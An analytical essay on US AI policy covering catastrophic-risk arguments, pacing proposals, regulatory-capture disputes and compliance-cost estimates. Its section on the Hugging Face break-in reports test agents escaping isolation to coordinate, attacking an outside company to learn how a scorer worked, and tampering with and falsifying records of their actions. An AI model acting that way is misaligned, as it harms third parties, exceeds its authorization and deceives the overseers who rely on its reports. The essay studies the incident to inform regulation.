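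Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that these abilities justify drastic rules. They point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and have become a mainstay of defense because defenders can use them too. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to get. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at risk. If they are right, a catastrophe is less likely than AI's abilities alone suggest, but still possible.

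### The break-in at Hugging Face

The argument that developers might lose control of AI depended mostly on theory and artificial tests until July 2026, when OpenAI lost control on a small scale.

On July 8, OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a message board it had not authorized, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers.

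Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had done so. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

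The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group. Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

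The incident shows that large numbers of agents can work together for days against their developer's wishes and attack an outsider for a test score, but not that they wanted power or meant to hurt anyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic acknowledged in a September essay that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This prediction assumes that capabilities will grow very quickly and that developers won't correct the behavior in time, and the incident is not evidence for either assumption.

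The investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the events of July 7 to 13. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact their findings, although Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals they noted. They took no payment from the company.

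Better isolation might well have stopped this attack, and a skeptic could call it an ordinary security failure, since OpenAI was testing hacking agents in an environment they could escape. But researchers thought stronger security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). IFP noted that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had since reported similar but less serious incidents. If one of the world's leading AI companies was careless, that is also a reason to make companies take more care.

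### Competition between companies

A developer that slows down to make its models safer may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Companies could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

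Amodei has also given evidence that companies can improve without being forced to. He calls this a "race to the top." When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company, though no law requires it. In the White House accord, six companies promised outside audits.

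These steps place some burden on companies, but they are much smaller than what Amodei thinks is necessary. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

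The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared the industry to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour. After reading the new essay, he raised the reduced speed in his comparison from 50 to 85.

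The gap between two weeks and a year or two fits the premise that companies won't hold back enough on their own. But competition may not fully explain it, because Amodei also wants AI's medical benefits soon and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### The timing of laws

Congress can take several years to pass a law, and AI can change greatly in that time. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pointed out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the leading developers. If Congress waits for a catastrophe before it starts work on a law, models may be far more dangerous by the time the law passes. IFP also warned that politicians under public pressure after a catastrophe could adopt draconian measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centers.

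Lawmakers can act too early, however, as Amodei himself argued. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork while overlooking the greatest dangers. He also dismissed the pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023. He thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones, and compared slowing down to study them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

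Kapoor and Narayanan added examples of officials overreacting to new technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption rules, and online banking now depends on encryption.

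Lawmakers can avoid both mistakes by acting after a warning but before a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a warning, but it was useful only because people found out about it. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* also suggested that state laws might be ill-equipped to handle such events, and found key limitations in the EU's reporting requirement. The premise is therefore most convincing for reporting rules, because a law can't require companies to report incidents that happened before it took effect.

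### Whether rules on developers would work

Frontier developers are few enough to supervise, and they hold information that outsiders can't get on their own. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, worked out why the agents acted as they did because OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that controlling a few developers is a brittle defense. Nuclear controls work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps research as well.

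Kapoor and Narayanan would rather improve resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Governments could fund AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids, pay people who report software flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biology. These measures would help whether an attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none. They admitted that resilience requires agencies to cooperate and Congress to spend money, and that the federal government is not known for doing this well.

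Their objection is strong against any plan to keep dangerous models out of circulation permanently, but weaker against giving defenders a few months' head start. They accepted that testing before release could do that if officials ran it well. Resilience also protects better against misuse than against loss of control. Excellent security makes a hospital safer from rogue agents, but it doesn't let the hospital find out what agents are doing inside OpenAI.

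Narayanan seems to see this difference too. In September he called fully autonomous RSI, in which AI improves itself with no people involved, a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. Anthropic included resilience measures in its June proposal. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much power the government needs than about which dangers are worth preparing for.

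Some in the AGI-governance camp think rules on American developers would do far too little. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, longer than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably require an agreement with Beijing.

### From transparency to pacing

In 2025 Anthropic asked for little more than disclosure. It backed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Amodei later said that transparency would let the public and scientists learn about the risks before anyone wrote stricter rules.

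By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come, largely because of what Mythos Preview could do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared frontier models to airplanes and called for regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. He wanted limits on this power to prevent political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

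Anthropic's accompanying proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. But it would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, staff at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed by July 28, and IFP later counted over 1,300. They were asking for the means to slow AI development, which a government could develop without using them.

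Amodei went further in September. He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what it might do. Under his plan, every frontier developer would first give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

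In November he outlined legislation based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly an employee's access would check whether safety practices worked.
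- **A speed limit.** Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** Safety work would have time to keep up with new capabilities.

The government could now block training and internal use as well as public release. That would greatly extend the June proposal, which mainly concerned models that companies wanted to sell or publish. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as adding that states should mostly remain free to pass stronger safety laws, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. He still opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable." He has noted that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself, when it calls for rules.

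Lifland estimated that if the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stressed that both figures were very uncertain. Whether such a delay would be too risky for the United States depends partly on how far ahead of China it is.

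### Preparing to slow down

IFP examined the three claims it found in the employees' letter. It judged that evidence supported the first, that companies are close to fully automating AI research, but that the timing was uncertain. The second and third claims, that automation would be dangerous and that building the option to pace is a good response, rested more on qualitative arguments. IFP could not rule them out, and thought they justified some preparation. It proposed five tests for any new policy. A rule should:

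- target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the feared risks never appear
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

Disclosure requirements pass these tests fairly easily. IFP recommended that Congress require companies to publish how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and describe how they intend their models to behave. It also recommended at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. If the forecasts are wrong, the country will have spent a modest sum to find that out.

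There is also a good case for mandatory testing, since the cyber risks are already here and the Hugging Face agents escaped during one of OpenAI's own tests. A power to block releases is harder to justify by IFP's standards, because officials could misuse it. Lifland supported the power but expected that disputed judgments would be unavoidable, because no one can measure the risks well.

A mandatory slowdown needs more evidence than either. Its supporters have to show that AI research will keep accelerating, that developers would use the extra time to make models safer, and that the benefit would outweigh the harm of delaying useful technology. So far they have mostly offered forecasts. They also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes for a year or two, while Lifland wants many years.

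IFP proposed deciding in advance what would justify slowing down. Experts would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing models. In August 2026, IFP did not think the automation of AI research justified this.

That judgment may not last long. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the threshold with METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed it.

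## Whether safety rules protect large AI companies

Anthropic wants the government to regulate frontier developers, and it is one of the richest companies the rules would cover. By August 2026 its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Critics think Anthropic wants the rules because it can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. If they are right, lawmakers who mean to prevent a catastrophe may end up protecting Anthropic's market share.

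The critics call this regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues set two conditions for it in their 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The policy has to harm the public interest, and it has to result from the industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a company's lobbying for a good law does not count as capture.

Most people in the AI debate use the term "regulatory capture" more narrowly than Wei and colleagues do. They follow the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described established firms supporting strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues' definition also includes companies persuading officials to weaken or drop rules.

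The AI industry is prone to either kind of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the technology changes fast, that companies know far more about it than regulators do, and that a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize how little they know ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the AI companies.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, published *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a well-known account of how such rules win support. In the 1970s he had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He recalled his surprise that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would get rid of them.

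Yandle explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers supported them because people who couldn't buy legal liquor would buy theirs. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

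Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" comparison to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, safe from startups and open-source competitors. He thought bootleggers usually won, and gave the example of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that the same banks were now much larger. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on his firm's podcast the following month.

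Andreessen also counted many apparent Baptists as bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them "to attack AI". This stretches the theory a long way, because a researcher's salary, though a financial interest, doesn't depend on shutting startups out of a market. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI as well as some concerns.

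### The accusation against Anthropic

At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and promised to keep "big tech, little tech" and all other developers on a level playing field (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He complained that the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, left smaller firms with endless compliance costs. According to Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*, he also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Officials can usefully ask the same question when an incumbent opposes regulation.

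That October, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, directed the accusation at Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark had just published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay that called AI a "real and mysterious creature". He wrote that he was afraid, whether or not AI was conscious, because something "fiendishly complex" was happening inside these systems that nobody could fully explain or predict.

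Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Amodei replied a week later that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This argument is convincing for startups that build products on Claude, but weaker for those that train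 competing models, which Anthropic would have a commercial reason to obstruct.

Most people in the dispute had a stake in it. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Axios' *New AI battle* asked whether Sacks was a hypocrite, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests. It also asked how Anthropic could express fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

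The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic denied that Amodei had said anything like that. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei answered that whether regulation protects big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage.

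Sacks replied that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He argued that US developers would wait in long lines to get their models approved while China's developers carried on. Kahn disagreed, writing that San Francisco's restaurants have to follow many rules, which big chains probably find easier than family businesses do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and safer food.

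Kahn's example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than starting a frontier AI company. The approval queue Sacks describes could matter more in AI, because a company with billions in revenue can wait two months for an approval, while a startup living on investors' money may run out of cash. This objection applies to licensing, however, and neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act makes anyone wait for approval.

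### What the accusation would prove

Sacks's charge mixes a claim about effects with a claim about motives. Safety rules may help large companies, and the companies may support them for that reason. People who believe both often conclude that the companies invented the danger.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a company could profit from a rule against a real danger, and even lobby for the rule out of greed. Yandle's bootleggers made money from Sunday closing, but their profits are no evidence about whether drinking harms people. Andreessen conceded the point, writing that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", and that critics of regulation had to answer the arguments on their merits as well as question people's motives.

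Companies can also benefit from a rule they support for other reasons. Albergotti (2025), drawing on years of judging corporate spin, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He saw the dispute as a real disagreement about what kind of technology AI is.

A financial motive is still a good reason to check a company's evidence, and much of what the public knows about Anthropic's most capable models comes from Anthropic. Evidence deserves more trust when it embarrasses the company that discloses it. The break-in at Hugging Face had an outside victim, and OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from losing control of its own agents.

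### What a fixed cost does to a small company

The main argument that rules favor incumbents is that compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year for staff, testing and audits. That would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 25 percent for a company with $20 million, which might give up.

Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting smaller companies. The table shows the same hypothetical $5 million cost with and without an exemption for companies that earn $500 million or less.

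| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if everyone must comply | Share of revenue with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and has a slight advantage over the largest. The company just above the revenue threshold now pays the largest share, about 17 times that of the $10 billion company. A revenue threshold therefore protects startups well but does less for a mid-sized challenger growing fast enough to threaten the leaders.

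Even that burden is small compared with the other costs of competing at the frontier. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulation could hardly keep newcomers out when training a single model costs a billion dollars. In the example, compliance would add 0.5 percent to that cost. Amodei himself thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much compute, and exempting companies from paperwork will not change that.

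Skeptics reply that a legislature can lower a threshold after companies have accepted the law. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal set its compute threshold at a tenth of the one in the state laws, though it kept a high revenue threshold. Compute also gets cheaper, so a compute threshold will cover more companies over time unless lawmakers raise it.

Safety rules may also burden exempt companies indirectly. A large developer that has to account for its models' risks can write contracts that require startups to keep records or undergo checks if they supply data or build on the model. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) noted that startups dispute Amodei's claim that the $500 million exemptions spare them. Frazier suggested judging the laws by companies' actual experience, and he warned that high compliance costs can concentrate power among incumbents,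 one of the dangers Amodei wants to avoid.

The best reply is that a testing rule could apply the same standard to all developers and still be much harder on those that release open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but a developer that has published its model's parameters can do neither. Officials might demand more certainty before a release that nobody can reverse.

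Some critics think Amodei's proposals are meant to protect large AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* claimed that he would send open-source models to "software jail". Amodei denies that he wants a ban. According to Capital Brief, he wants safety tests to be compulsory for any sufficiently capable model, whether or not it is open-weight. He also asked the government to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a frontier model. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to developers with weaker safeguards, so there are security reasons for a crackdown, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations of its main product.

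### Who wanted SB 1047?

An executive's reasons for supporting regulation are hard to know, but companies' positions on a particular bill are easier to see. California's SB 1047, which legislators passed in August 2024, is a good test because it would have put real burdens on frontier developers.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and the state attorney general could sue.

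OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed this bill, which suggests that they did not want strict rules to keep newcomers out. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead.

Anthropic first asked legislators to soften the bill, partly by limiting the state's powers to act before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then about a year old and trying to catch up, also said that California should probably pass it.

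Investors and startups were among the bill's loudest opponents, although it exempted almost every startup. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against it, and the startup investor Y Combinator organized a letter from founders. They worried that large companies would stop publishing the open-weight models on which many startups build. The worry was reasonable, but it led startups to oppose the bill alongside Meta, which fits poorly with the theory that incumbents use regulation against startups.

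Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Lawmakers had limited it to the largest and most expensive models, partly to spare small companies. In his veto message, Newsom objected that this limit could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions.

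The pattern repeated a year later with SB 53, a much lighter law. According to Nolan, Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back it. Most large developers have therefore not acted as if they expected safety laws to protect them.

This evidence does not rule out self-interest on Anthropic's part. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. This theory fits Anthropic better than Sacks's does, because it explains why the company supported SB 53 while its largest rivals did not. If it is right, the rules would mainly burden OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the public might well benefit if those companies had to match Anthropic's precautions.

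### How companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Experts in only three interviews discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of these experts thought AI developers weren't yet trying to do this because their products weren't yet a commercial success, which is no longer true of Anthropic.

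The most common concern, which came up in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Experts said that companies regularly told officials that winning an arms race with China required avoiding regulation. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews. Wei and colleagues cited a finding that industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. They added that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

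The sample was small, and the interviewees were giving opinions about influence that mostly happens out of sight. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The researchers also warned that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is going on, and they questioned whether some companies that make such accusations are sincere.

A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), examined 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that matched one of its patterns of corporate capture. Among the most common were claims that "regulation stifles innovation". The count measures how often such claims appear, but a company can make such a claim sincerely, and it is sometimes true. To call it capture, one has to show that the regulation would have served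 the public.

Companies can also influence policy through research. In 2024, a group of academics and industry figures published a proposal for "evidence-based" AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the proposal's 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research and the co-founders of several AI firms, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The proposal may still be sound, but it should have disclosed that some of its authors had money at stake in the rules it discussed.

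### Who gains from light rules

Yandle's theory also applies to deregulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applied it to deregulation under the first Trump administration and found the pattern universal, though which moral arguments succeed depends on the party in power. In AI, people who sincerely fear Chinese dominance can play the Baptists' part for companies that want to avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race makes any limit on corporate power look unpatriotic.

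Investors, chip makers and AI developers could all gain from light regulation. Venture capitalists own shares in startups, and those shares would be worth less if the startups had to pay for compliance or lost access to open-weight models. Chip makers sell more when developers train larger models sooner. Developers can avoid audits, release products earlier and keep embarrassing incidents private. These gains gave OpenAI, Google and Meta reasons to oppose SB 1047, whatever they believed about innovation.

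Both sides have paid to elect politicians who agree with them. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz said it would support "like-minded candidates" and oppose those who would "kill America's advanced technological future". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

In August 2025, the firm joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other backers to launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

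These sums are what the groups raised early in the campaign and may differ from their final spending. Anthropic was also only one of Public First Action's potential donors, but Leading the Future started with about six times as much as Anthropic gave. If money is a sign of self-interest, the competitiveness camp is at least as open to that charge as the safety camp. But donors' interests don't refute either the argument about China or the argument about catastrophe.

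### Who should set the pace?

Some of Anthropic's critics want much more regulation. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) in September 2026 about Amodei's first pacing essay. Karpf thought Amodei was sincere but put his commercial ambitions first, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

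Karpf's main example was the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that they would not be independent if Anthropic's funders paid them, and that they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of what the staff beside them earned. He thought they might end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in scandal.

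Karpf's criticism is strongest against voluntary promises, such as the White House accord, and weaker against the legislation Amodei outlined in November, which the government would enforce. A compulsory slowdown could still benefit Anthropic. If every frontier developer has to wait before using a new model to build the next one, the leading company has a better chance of staying ahead.

Karpf wanted the government to write and enforce the rules, and he cited former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the commission could already do much more. But public agencies can be captured too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this can happen without corruption, and that groups outside the AI industry also have an interest in influencing regulators. Lawyers, universities and health-care businesses might press a central AI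 regulator to protect them from competition with AI.

To make capture harder, Wei and colleagues recommended that governments hire more technical experts, that researchers have funding from outside the industry, and that officials disclose more about their dealings with companies. The risk of capture also depends on the rule. Officials who collect and publish safety reports can do few favors for a company, so it has much less to gain from influencing them than from influencing an agency that can block a competitor's model for months.

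## What regulation costs AI developers

A rule burdens a company in four ways. The company pays for tests, auditors and lawyers. Its engineers and managers spend time on compliance that they could have spent on the product. It may release the product later. Some projects never start, because somebody decides that the idea isn't worth the trouble of complying.

Direct spending is the easiest cost to measure because it appears in invoices and payroll records, though companies seldom publish them. Staff time is harder to measure because few engineers record the hours they spend in meetings with lawyers. An outsider can't measure delay without knowing when the company would have released its product if the rule didn't exist. Projects that never started leave no records, so economists estimate them by comparing companies that face a rule with similar ones that don't.

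Each camp emphasizes the costs that help its case. The AGI-governance camp usually cites direct spending, which is small compared with a frontier developer's budget. The competitiveness camp talks more about delay and lost projects. In Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Frazier compared AI developers to housing developers, who may build elsewhere if approval is slow and unpredictable. Such losses could be much larger than the cost of testing, but they are much harder to check.

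Rules that delay a new model can cost its developer sales. Suppose a developer has sales of $65 billion a year, about Anthropic's rate in August 2026, and a new model would raise that by 10 percent. Holding the model back for 30 days would cost about $530 million in sales, although the developer might recover some of them later. This cost would come mainly from licensing, advance review and pacing, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to delay a release.

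Lawmakers can also limit the delay. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that federal testers examine frontier models before release, but that developers be allowed to go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. But Khan (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff to finish the tests on time.

### Alexander's estimate

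In his November 2025 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated how much laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would cost an AI developer. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. The testing would add 0.1 percent to the lower figure.

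Alexander then asked some people who worked in AI labs whether this seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested about 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the stricter rules he expected advocates to seek next.

Some figures from 2026 support his $25 million. The Institute for Progress recommended at least $84 million a year for the federal center that tests AI models. Even that amount, which would cover many companies' models, is only a third of 1 percent of the cost of a $25 billion training run. But testing may be getting more expensive. OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 involved tens of thousands of agents, which must have used a lot of compute.

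The $25 billion is harder to check because developers rarely publish what a training run costs. If a run cost $1 billion, the same testing would add 2.5 percent. Revenue is a firmer basis for comparison. For Anthropic, $25 million is about 0.04 percent of a year's revenue at the August rate, and $250 million would be 0.4 percent. For a developer just above the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, $25 million would be 5 percent. Alexander's conclusion is sound for the largest companies but less so for the smallest ones that the laws cover.

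Alexander's 1 percent estimate for indirect costs has much weaker support, since it came from informal conversations with people he didn't name. It also matters more, because delays could outweigh all the costs he counted. He estimated that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 2 percent increase in costs would shorten a lead by three to six days, while a rule that delayed every model by a month would shorten it by several times as much.

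### What the critics' own numbers show

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that usually favors light regulation, opposed the RAISE Act, but his estimate was much lower than Alexander's. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked several AI models to read the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Even if lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour, a wage that economists used in a study for California's government, the first year would cost at most about $283,000.

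Asking language models for estimates is a weak method, and Rinehart took their wide range of answers as a sign of how unpredictable the law might be. He also counted hours of work, so the estimate may leave out the compute that tests use. But the estimate doesn't support the idea that paperwork alone would burden a frontier developer.

Official estimates aren't much more reliable. An earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), looked at a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required quarterly reports from developers of advanced models. The department expected the reports to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Trade groups said this was far too low. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates and found one too low by as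 much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

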